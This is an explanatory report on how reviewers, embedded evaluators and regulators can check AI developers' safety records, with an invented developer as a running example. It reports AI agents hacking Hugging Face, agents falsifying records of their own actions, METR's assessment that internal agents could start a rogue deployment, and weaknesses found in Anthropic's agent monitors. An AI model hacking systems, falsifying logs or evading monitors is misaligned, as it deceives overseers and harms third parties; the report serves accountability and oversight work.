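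A reviewer can partly check whether all recipients got the same text. METR could compare the private and public texts directly, and in 2025 it confirmed that Anthropic had marked each redaction in the public report where it occurred. This gave readers some assurance that the company had not quietly altered other passages. The 2026 check was slightly less complete because METR wrote the updated versions of its reviews before Anthropic had published its final text. METR expected the content to match, though perhaps not the exact wording, and promised another review if a change affected its opinion. Comparing the two versions also does not show what the company gave to its board or to a regulator.

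A review of documents is a weak check on whether a record is complete, because the developer selects the documents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives an example. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, the company found a set it had missed in an earlier search, which had turned up three break-ins by Claude models. The missed transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

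Anthropic discovered the gap while preparing material for METR, so the prospect of outside review helped. But the transcript of the January incident already existed while METR was reviewing the Opus 4.6 report in February and March. Anthropic had not yet identified the incident, so it could not have disclosed it even if it answered honestly. A reviewer should therefore ask a company not only whether it knows of any incidents, but also how it looked for them and which logs it left out of the search.

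A reviewer can test whether a decision record rests on true evidence by comparing figures, looking for contradictions and asking for the data behind a summary. These checks catch mistakes more easily than lies. METR acknowledged in 2025 that it had to assume good faith for many of Anthropic's claims, and that its practices would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. Anthropic supplied the documents and answered the questions, so someone trying to deceive METR could have kept the two consistent.

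One example is effective compute, an estimate of how much computation a model's training would have needed if training methods had stayed the same. Anthropic used the increase between models to argue that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than its predecessor. METR considered the figures material to its assessment, and Anthropic explained how it had calculated them, but METR could not directly verify them. If Marlow had run the virus test five times and recorded only the lowest score, its report could be consistent and still wrong. A reviewer would need access to the test logs, or a chance to run the test again, to discover the problem.

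**Does the record support its conclusion?** Document review works best for this check, if the reviewer knows the subject. In its May review, METR noticed that Anthropic had argued only against full automation of AI research. Progress could still accelerate dangerously if models ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction. METR also wanted an argument for treating AI research as an early sign of automation in other fields, but did not investigate this deeply because it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity.

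Those two objections did not require secret information, and neither did METR's doubt, based on its own earlier experiments, that people can judge how much AI affects their work. A careful reader of the public report could have raised three of the four significant issues in the updated May review. The other, that employees could not give a very low probability, depended on the survey questions, which Anthropic had shared in confidence.

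## What does working inside the company let an evaluator check?

Evaluators who work inside an AI company can look for some evidence themselves instead of relying on the documents it chooses to send. In an embedded assessment, outsiders get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. METR carried out the first one at a leading AI company in March 2026. By December, Anthropic was hosting a METR team and OpenAI had signed agreements with four organisations.

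Choosing what to inspect helps an evaluator most with two of the five checks: whether a record is complete and whether its evidence is true. How much it helps depends on the terms of access. In the early assessments, developers still limited the scope, prepared the data or kept the right to refuse requests.

### Examining a record without taking a copy

Embedded assessment is a form of structured access, in which an outsider examines a system or record without receiving a copy. Toby Shevlane set out the idea in *Structured Access* (2022) as a way to release AI models. Shevlane argued that a developer could keep a model on its own computers and let people use it remotely under rules the developer could enforce, instead of having to either give the model away or keep it secret.

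*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020), by Andrew Trask and colleagues, had already described this problem for information in general. Someone who receives a copy of a file can use it for anything, and it is often hard to show one fact without showing others stored with it. Trask and colleagues wanted arrangements that reveal only the result a recipient needs. The recipient must also be able to verify what went in and what came out, and the parties must settle who can change the rules.

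Marlow, the invented developer, has this problem with its virus test. An auditor may need to know only how many times the company ran the test and what the model scored each time, but the logs that record this also contain the test questions and the model's answers.

The simplest arrangement is a supervised reading room. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research centre GovAI, collects examples from other fields. In patent lawsuits, one side reads the other's source code on secured computers at a law office, where staff log every inspection and nobody may remove a copy. European Central Bank inspectors work in a lockable room at the bank they are inspecting, with read-only access to its systems. A room like this would stop people from copying Marlow's training settings but not from remembering them, so Marlow might also want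 evaluators to wait before taking a job with a competitor.

Evaluators can't read millions of log entries in a locked room, but a secure computing environment lets them analyse the entries where they are stored. Researchers who study confidential health records work this way, and staff screen their results before anything leaves the system. In the strictest version, researchers submit queries and receive only approved results, so they never see an individual record. Marlow's auditor could query the logs this way and learn that they contain five test runs, without seeing any of the questions about viruses.

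That answer is reliable only if the logs are complete. If Marlow had loaded one run and left out the other four, the auditor would get an accurate count of an incomplete record. The auditor also has to know what to ask. Someone on site can notice an unexplained gap, ask an engineer about it and request the missing files, which is one reason Charnock and colleagues favour embedded work.

Working inside the company can also be safer for the developer. Remote testing often means sending login credentials over the internet, which exposes the developer to weaknesses in the evaluator's security. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents, though it believes the attackers accessed nothing sensitive.

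### The Frontier Risk Report

Evaluators can get deep access without working inside the company. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought. Each company also answered a detailed questionnaire about what its models could do and how it used and monitored them. The exercise covered February 16 to March 16 and was not tied to any release, so METR could examine models that the public might never use.

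METR asked whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it highly resistant to the companies' countermeasures. It expected agents to become substantially better at this within months.

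METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies could not veto the public report, although Anthropic could veto METR's reviews of its risk reports. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication as notice, without asking for approval.

A company could also withdraw without public notice at any point before it approved the use of its information, for instance if it disliked its private report. Readers therefore can't tell whether any company besides the four that finished had taken part.

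Another weakness is that METR relies on good working relationships with AI companies. METR wrote that this had affected its judgement calls and the design of the pilot, including the silent exit. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions and mentioned them only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

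METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the pilot the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development to date. That may be right, but METR also acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. METR stands by its conclusions, and this admission is a reason to trust what the report does say, but also a reason not to be reassured when the report doesn't criticize a company.

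### Three weeks at Anthropic and six days at OpenAI

The Frontier Risk Report drew on METR's first embedded assessment, which an Anthropic employee had initiated separately. In March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor its internal AI agents. The exercise uncovered several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. METR described one as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure. Anthropic fixed another in less than 24 hours.

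A document review would probably have missed these weaknesses, because Anthropic could not have written down flaws it had not found. But the assessment covered only part of the monitoring. Charnock and colleagues point out that METR's account does not mention any test of what happens after a monitor raises an alarm, such as whether the right person reviews it in time.

The investigation at OpenAI that summer involved more people but much less time. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

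The evaluators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions for the investigation, including which models had taken part, what instructions they had, and whether they had tried to conceal their actions. Six were close to questions METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind, and OpenAI requested the seventh. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. The team also did not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training.

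The evaluators could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said was also unavailable to its own researchers. They also could not take data directly from OpenAI's systems and had to request datasets that OpenAI's staff prepared. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, partly to learn how staff had put the datasets together.

The first dataset contained about 285 transcripts, which record what individual agents did and how they reasoned. OpenAI had selected them by searching for signs of the break-in, a method that could miss agents that had helped in less obvious ways. After METR noted this limitation, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for agents that had used a shared message board. Some of these were already in the first set.

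METR could then test whether the new set was complete. It picked 100 messages from the board at random and tried to find the transcript in which an agent had written each one. It estimated that it had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. This is a much stronger check than asking a company whether it has left anything out, although METR still depended on OpenAI for the copy of the message board.

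The transcripts were so long that the evaluators had AI agents do much of the analysis, using about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI. These agents made mistakes that the evaluators were sometimes slow to notice, and METR expected that others remained. The transcripts themselves were not fully reliable either, because in roughly 7% of them the agents under investigation had falsified some of the record of their own actions, though METR found only small-scale cases.

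OpenAI had planned for METR to spend two days on site, and invited the team back twice. METR substantially revised and expanded its report each time, so the report would have been noticeably worse if the investigation had ended on schedule. METR also admitted that it was aware throughout that it might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in, and that this influenced what it wrote and redacted.

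### Seven design choices

Charnock and colleagues drew on these early assessments and on inspections in other industries to identify seven questions that a developer and an evaluator should settle before an assessment begins.

| Question | Main options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal AI agents, restrictions on those agents, model alignment | At least all three |
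| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with the same access as employees doing similar work |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible period, continuously | Continuously |
| When do assessments happen? | When the developer chooses, on a schedule, after certain events, unannounced | Continuous work, plus investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
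| What terms apply? | Access rights, security rules, independence, legal protection | Agree on all four in advance |
| What does the public learn? | Nothing, that a review took place, a summary, a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board, a government body | A named senior employee, then the board or a similar body |

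Under the recommendation on access, evaluators would get any further information they asked for unless the developer gave them a specific reason for refusing. They would also check each source against the others. For example, a document might state that monitoring covers nearly all agent activity, an engineer might know of an exception, and a test of the live system could show whether the exception matters.

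The argument for continuous access is that findings go out of date quickly. Developers keep giving their internal agents new tools and permissions, so a system that passed a test in March may be quite different by June. Continuous access also lets evaluators check that a fix still works months later. But few organisations are qualified to do this work, and a team that stays for years may grow too close to the developer. Charnock et al. suggest having the team's colleagues who do not work at the developer review the findings from time to time.

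If evaluators can't have continuous access, the timing of their visits matters. A developer that chooses when to invite them may do so when it expects a good result, and one that knows the date in advance can tidy its files. Nuclear and food inspectors deal with this by arriving unannounced. Unannounced visits are harder at an AI company, where evaluators may need vetting, company laptops and supervision, and they add little when what is being inspected would be difficult to stage.

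Charnock and colleagues treat reporting to government as a later step, for grave problems that a company's board has failed to address. They worry that developers would be less willing to take part in voluntary assessments if evaluators could go straight to the authorities.

Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much confidence an audit can provide. They range from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of a system, to AAL-4, continuous verification that should hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for developers of frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. The higher levels still need technical work before auditors can use them. The six days of work with datasets that OpenAI had prepared produced useful results but belongs near the bottom of this scale.

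### What the companies promised and what they agreed to

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. The evaluators would have ongoing access, desks in Anthropic's offices, company laptops, and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then also promised employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support, which commits their companies to little.

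Anthropic announced in October that the METR team had started. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents the arrangement as a way for the company to be publicly accountable for its decisions without publishing everything. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has six members, and Anthropic can still require some redactions. Anthropic heavily redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removing most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

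OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine the methods meant to control them or their successors.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public terms for this kind of access. For six weeks from early December, Transluce will examine the tests OpenAI uses to detect behaviour such as deception. Its staff can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI keeps for internal use, and read selected tests, many old transcripts and some of OpenAI's safety documentation. OpenAI must approve each team member and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce says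 this is not comparable to "employee-like" access.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme but argues that it does not meet the commitment Altman made on September 12. Other AI safety researchers also think it falls far short of what OpenAI promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

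### What evaluators can check, and what they may still miss

Working inside the company helps an evaluator most in checking whether a record is complete. An embedded evaluator at Marlow with access to internal messages could search for objections to the release and find the dissenting memo without knowing it existed. Employees may also tell a visitor things they have never raised with management. But some may watch what they say, or move sensitive conversations to places the evaluator can't see.

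Evaluators can also test the evidence directly. At Marlow, they could check the 58% score by counting the runs of the virus test in the logs and repeating the test with the same tools. They could also look for signs that the model had recognised the test, the concern the researcher raised in the memo. These checks require access to the model as well as the paperwork, and the team at OpenAI did not have access to the main model.

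An evaluator on site on March 12, when Marlow's leaders approved the release, could check the date of the sign-off by seeing it that day, but one who arrived in May would have to rely on the file's edit history, which Marlow's own administrators might be able to alter.

An evaluator inside the company could compare the versions of a record that went to the board, a regulator and customers, but only if its agreement with the company covered all of them. METR did not see OpenAI's own report on the Hugging Face incident before publication, and checking the report's claims was outside the agreed scope.

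Document review already works well for judging whether the record supports its conclusion, so working on site helps less with that. It would help more if evaluators attended the meetings where leaders decide on a release, because they could hear which reasons influenced the decision. The early assessments focused on safeguards and model behaviour. Charnock and colleagues note that attending meetings can reveal whether companies depart from their written processes when making deployment decisions, but they discuss assessing governance in its own right only in an appendix on other possible uses of embedded assessments.

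The agreements also bar Transluce from publishing results about OpenAI's internal-only models, so its public report would omit a serious problem in one of them. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could act on them.

OpenAI's assessors have some protection against quiet obstruction. Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo Research may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Outsiders can ask about a published refusal, unlike the silent exit in METR's pilot. But evaluators can report a refusal only if they knew what to request. If Marlow had run the virus test five times and kept four of the runs on a computer outside the agreed scope, an evaluator would find one run, a log that matched it, and no refusal to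 report.

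## What do regulators receive in confidence, and what can they do with it?

The EU's AI Office can read a developer's full case for releasing a model, demand the evidence behind it, and have the model tested. California's regulator receives only summaries of the risk from models that companies use internally, and New York's will start receiving similar summaries in January 2027. Illinois will require a yearly independent audit from 2028. The private auditor will see more than the state, which will get a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

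The law protects these filings from general release, except for the audit report, which the company must also publish. The table covers only the laws that created the filings. A state attorney general may have wider powers of investigation under other laws.

| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the company files | Model Report, with reasons, test results and safeguards | Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | The same kind of summaries | The same kind of summaries, plus a redacted audit report |
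| Who receives it | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency; the audit report also goes to the Attorney General |
| Power to demand the underlying evidence | Yes | None stated | None stated, but the office can add reporting rules | None stated for the state; the auditor has access |
| Power to test the model | Yes | None stated | None stated | None stated |
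| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

### The EU Model Report

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out what a Model Report must contain. In this report, a signatory of the EU code explains why it considers a model's risks acceptable. The code's safety and security chapter applies to models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones, which could cause large-scale harm.

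In the most important part, the company must justify in detail why the remaining risk is acceptable and state what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. It must also describe how it decided to proceed and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. Other parts cover the model and its training, the threats considered, the safeguards and their limitations, and all test results relevant to the risks, including how staff ran and scored each test.

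For each relevant test, the company must also give the AI Office at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and more if the office asks. It must include any transcript that materially affects how a reader would understand a risk. The state filings have no such requirement.

The report is due by the time the company places the model on the market. The company may make only the redactions required by national security laws that apply to it, so it cannot withhold a passage because the passage reveals a trade secret or an embarrassing result. For an American developer, those laws could include American ones.

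A company can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. The company must still send an interim report without delay, giving its reasons for proceeding and any major changes to the wider risk landscape. Suppose Marlow, the invented developer, used this option when it released Marlow 4 on March 12. The AI Office would have Marlow's reasons at once, but the sample transcripts and the details of the six failed safeguard tests might not arrive until early April, after Marlow's March 26 deadline for blocking the sixth method.

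Companies must revise a Model Report when they have grounds to believe that something, such as a serious incident or a near miss, has materially undermined the report's justification. For their most capable models, they must also send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a more capable model will reach the market in less than a month. Each update must include a version number, a date and an explanation of the changes.

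The public receives much less. Under the Code, companies publish a summary of the report only if and as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. They need not publish a summary for a model that meets the Code's test for being at least as safe as a suitable reference model. The company initially judges whether these conditions apply.

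Article 78 of the AI Act protects the full report by requiring officials to keep what they receive secure and to respect the confidentiality of trade secrets and source code. The Commission may still exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it adequately.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and information from a developer. If these don't establish whether the developer has complied, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The evaluators' access can extend to the source code. The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

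The Commission can fine a company for refusing access to a model, and for answering a request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. It can therefore use the Model Report as a starting point and ask for the logs behind any claim it doubts.

The Code's list of what the report must contain does not include internal objections, so Marlow could describe how it reached its decision without attaching the researcher's dissenting memo. The report is also required when a company places a model on the market, so a system that only the company's own staff use, such as Anthropic's Model 2, does not appear to trigger a report of its own. The AI Office might still learn of such a system from the report on another model, because each report must outline how the company plans to develop its model over the next six months, including any use of other AI models in that work.

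### California's summaries of internal risk

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Large developers are those with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A catastrophic risk is a risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage, in certain ways, such as by helping to make a weapon or escaping its developer's control.

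Internal use is worth asking about because companies often run more advanced models internally than they offer to the public, sometimes with fewer safeguards (Narayan, 2026, *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*). Most of the agents that hacked Hugging Face in July were copies of an unreleased OpenAI research model.

The summaries are due every three months, unless the developer chooses another reasonable schedule and tells the office in writing. SB 53 does not specify what a summary must contain, so a company could probably comply with a page or two. The duty also depends on the company having made an assessment. Each large developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing risk from internal use, but it writes that framework itself.

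When a developer releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. The state receives nothing extra in confidence about the release decision, so officials in the emergency office who wanted to know why Marlow had released Marlow 4 would start with the same summary as Marlow's customers.

The emergency office must restrict the internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and they are exempt from requests under the California Public Records Act. The California Legislature justified the exemption by finding that such documents may contain information that could threaten public safety.

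The restrictions may also keep the summaries from other officials. SB 53 expressly allows the emergency office to pass safety incident reports to the Legislature, the governor and other agencies, but the clause does not mention the internal-use summaries. The Attorney General, who alone can sue a company for violating SB 53, is not a named recipient of the summaries.

The emergency office has no express power to demand the assessment behind a summary, question the people who wrote it or test the model. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered and a far smaller share for the largest.

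Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow and mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour. According to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the OpenAI hack fell outside the law.

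California may soon require more. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules, including a "kill switch" requirement he had vetoed in 2024, as Kuang reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026). On November 18, the governor's press release *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight.

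### New York's amended RAISE Act

New York's law does not give the state's Attorney General the right to see a developer's unredacted safety protocol. The original version would have, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, but the legislature substantially rewrote it before it took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 on the understanding that it would be amended, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. The amendments bring the law closer to California's, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive developers' filings from January 1, 2027.

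Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the main filing will be the same kind of internal-use summary as in California, but the regulator will have more control over it. Developers must file every three months unless the regulator agrees to a different schedule. The regulator can pass summaries to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the Attorney General, who can sue. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

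The office can also write rules. If it decides that more information would improve safety and transparency, it may consider additional reporting requirements. The law's examples include information about the aftermath of an incident. The office could try to use this power to require test results with each summary, though a developer might object that such a rule went beyond the statute. California's law gives its emergency office no similar power.

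The secrecy clause in the RAISE Act exempts internal-use assessments filed under section 1421 from public-records requests, but the duty to file them is in section 1422. The legislature fairly clearly meant to exempt them, and a separate sentence protects reports that the office passes to other government bodies. A journalist seeking the assessments could still try to argue that the exemption does not cover them.

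### Illinois and the audit report

According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois became the third state with such a law on July 6, 2026, and the first to require independent audits. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers will have to send the state's emergency management agency internal-use summaries like those California requires, and they must hire an outside auditor every year starting January 1, 2028.

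The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* entitles the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the law. The company may require the auditor to read documents on its premises, keep them confidential, and take no notes or copies. This is the reading-room form of structured access, but the auditor has a legal right to see the materials, which METR's reviewers did not have.

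The government's access is much narrower. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) describes the same arrangement. If officials ask to see the report, the company must let them, but still "with redactions".

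The law exempts from public-records requests any unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers that the agency or the Attorney General may hold, which suggests that legislators expected officials to see more. Officials might obtain these documents in a lawsuit or investigation, but the law does not entitle them to copies. The company must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward, so the report should still exist when someone has grounds to demand it.

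The audit also has a limited purpose. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls and judge whether the company has substantially complied with the law's requirements on its framework, public reports and internal-use summaries. The law does not require the auditor to judge whether the risk from a particular model was acceptable, so a company that wrote an undemanding framework could follow it and receive a good report.

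The rules on independence are stricter than those for the voluntary reviews. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor that hopes to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient.

If Marlow were large enough for the law to apply, the auditor could ask for the dissenting memo to check whether Marlow had handled the objection as its framework required. If the auditor found that it had not, the report would have to describe any material deviation, but Marlow could redact passages to protect trade secrets or security. State officials might then see that passages were missing without being able to read them.

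### Voluntary sharing with government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) specialise in testing models, which the state offices have no stated power to do. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, access to major new models before and after their release. The UK institute also tests companies' models by agreement.

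OpenAI described some of the results in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025). CAISI found two security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for a user. The weaknesses were previously unknown, so OpenAI could not have included them in a filing. It fixed them within one business day. UK AISI tested safeguards against biological misuse, using non-public safeguard prototypes and versions of models without the usual refusals.

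But an institute that tests a model may not see why the company decided to release it. At Marlow, government testers might repeat the virus test and get a score well above 58% without learning that a researcher had predicted this in a memo. Because the sharing is voluntary, a company can offer narrower access next time. The institutes can warn a developer, but these agreements don't let them stop a release.

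### Federal proposals

The United States had no federal law requiring such filings in early December 2026. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers should have to write and publish safety frameworks, and it presents the state laws as inspiration for a possible federal bill. The leading proposals in Congress would go well beyond that.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so the regulator could withhold approval until it had the evidence it wanted. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Representative Lori Trahan's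 FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

None of the three would override stronger state laws, but the White House created a task force by executive order in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court, as Spangler reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). California's law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, so a federal customer could in principle insist on confidentiality terms that limit what the state receives.

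Federal rules could also redirect incident reports. SB 53 allows the emergency office to accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule, even if that rule does not require any report to California. New York's law has a similar option, but developers that use it must send copies of their federal reports to the state at the same time.

### Who reads the filings?

All three state laws require officials to review developers' reports of critical safety incidents, but none expressly requires anyone to review the internal-use summaries. An official could file a summary unread without breaking the law, and the public might never find out, because the annual reports the laws require cover incidents and do not have to discuss the summaries.

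New York was still building its office when developers began to register. In September it announced its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at an AI security company. The Attorney General announced a separate enforcement unit on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A compliance lawyer can notice that a filing is late or contradicts a published framework, but judging whether a model deliberately underperformed on a test takes different expertise.

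States may find it harder to hire skilled people than to raise money. New York and Illinois will both charge large developers for the cost of administering their laws, so their budgets can grow with the work, though California's law has no such fee. But the states are competing for skilled people with the AI companies, the auditors and each other. Illinois partly avoids this problem by requiring its auditors to have experience working with experts in the safety of advanced models.

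Narayan suggests that New York could share confidential reports with other states through an existing platform for financial regulators. One skilled team could then examine a filing on behalf of several states.

The AI Office, by contrast, is entitled to so much information that it may struggle to review it all closely. Every signatory with a model that poses systemic risk must send it a full report and keep that report up to date. METR's reviewers spent weeks and asked many questions examining one developer's argument, and a skilled reader at the AI Office would probably need as long. The Commission can bring in independent experts to evaluate a model, but someone first has to read the report closely enough to see that an evaluation is needed.

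### Applying the five checks

The answers below assume that each authority uses the powers it has and employs people who can understand what they receive.

| Check | EU AI Office | California and New York | Illinois | Government institutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the record exist at the stated date? | From the day of filing | Only the summary, from the day of filing | The auditor can look for dated files, perhaps a year later | Only documents they receive |
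| Is it the same for all recipients? | Can demand other versions | Can compare the summary with public texts | The auditor can compare versions | Seldom |
| Is it complete? | Partly, using the Code's list | No | The auditor can look for gaps | No |
| Does it rest on true evidence? | Can have the model tested | No | The auditor can inspect documents | Yes, for what they test |
| Does it support its conclusion? | Yes | Rarely | Mostly outside the audit's purpose | Only in part |

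A filing is better evidence of a date than a customer's saved copy, because an official body holds it and the company cannot change it afterwards. This applies only to what the company files. If Marlow sent the AI Office its reasons on March 12, it could not later replace them with better ones, but it could still change the date on a memo it had never sent.

A developer with internal models will have to send similar summaries to California, New York and Illinois, which could let officials compare them. The developer would find it hard to explain why a risk appeared in one summary but not in another. To make the comparison, though, officials would have to exchange the summaries, and only New York's law expressly allows that.

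Employees can tell regulators about gaps that no official would think to ask about. SB 53 protects staff who handle the risk of critical incidents by barring developers from using contracts or threats to silence them. These staff can tell the Attorney General about a violation, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Illinois's law extends this protection to reports to its emergency management agency. Marlow's researcher probably works in such a role, but the memo asks only for a month's delay because of a doubtful test. The researcher might not be confident that a doubtful test amounts to a specific and substantial danger, and could reasonably decide not to report it.

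Even the AI Office has to rely on the company for much of its evidence. The samples in a Model Report should be random, but the company draws them. If Marlow left out its less favourable runs of the virus test, it would breach the Code, which requires every relevant result. But the office might discover the breach only by having the model tested again.

Officials who receive only a summary can rarely judge the argument behind it. A sentence such as "We assessed the risk from internal use and found it low" could describe months of careful testing or a single meeting, and California's emergency office has no stated power to find out which.

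## What can a cryptographic commitment prove?

Filing a document with a regulator stops a company from changing it later. A cryptographic commitment does the same for a document that the company hasn't sent to anyone. The company publishes a short value that fixes the document's content without revealing it, and anyone who later receives the document can check it against that value. This can prove that the document existed by a certain date and that two readers have the same text, but not that the document is true or that the company committed to everything it should have.

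### From a hash to a commitment

A simple commitment starts with a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a 32-byte hash whether the file is one word or a 186-page risk report. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, and trial and error would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts.

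Publishing a record's hash commits the publisher to the record's content but does not always keep that content secret. Suppose Marlow, the invented developer, published the hash of a one-word decision known to be either "approve" or "reject". An outsider could hash both words and see which result matched. They could find a test score in whole percentages the same way, in at most 101 guesses.

To prevent this, Marlow can add a long random number before hashing:

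C = H(r || m)

H is the hash function, m is the record, r is the random number, and the two bars mean that Marlow joins r and m end to end. Marlow publishes C and keeps r secret. If r is 256 bits long, an outsider who wanted to test whether the record is the word "approve" would have to try that word with about 10⁷⁷ possible random numbers. To open the commitment, Marlow gives the recipient r and m, and the recipient computes the hash and compares it with C.

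*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), a paper on certifying private AI models, sets out the two properties a commitment needs. It must be hiding, meaning that C leaks nothing about m, and binding, meaning that nobody can feasibly open the same C to two different messages. The random number makes Marlow's commitment hiding, and the difficulty of finding two inputs with the same hash makes it binding.

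The random number also needs a fixed length. Otherwise Marlow could commit to "not approved", later claim that "not" was the end of the random number, and open the commitment as "approved".

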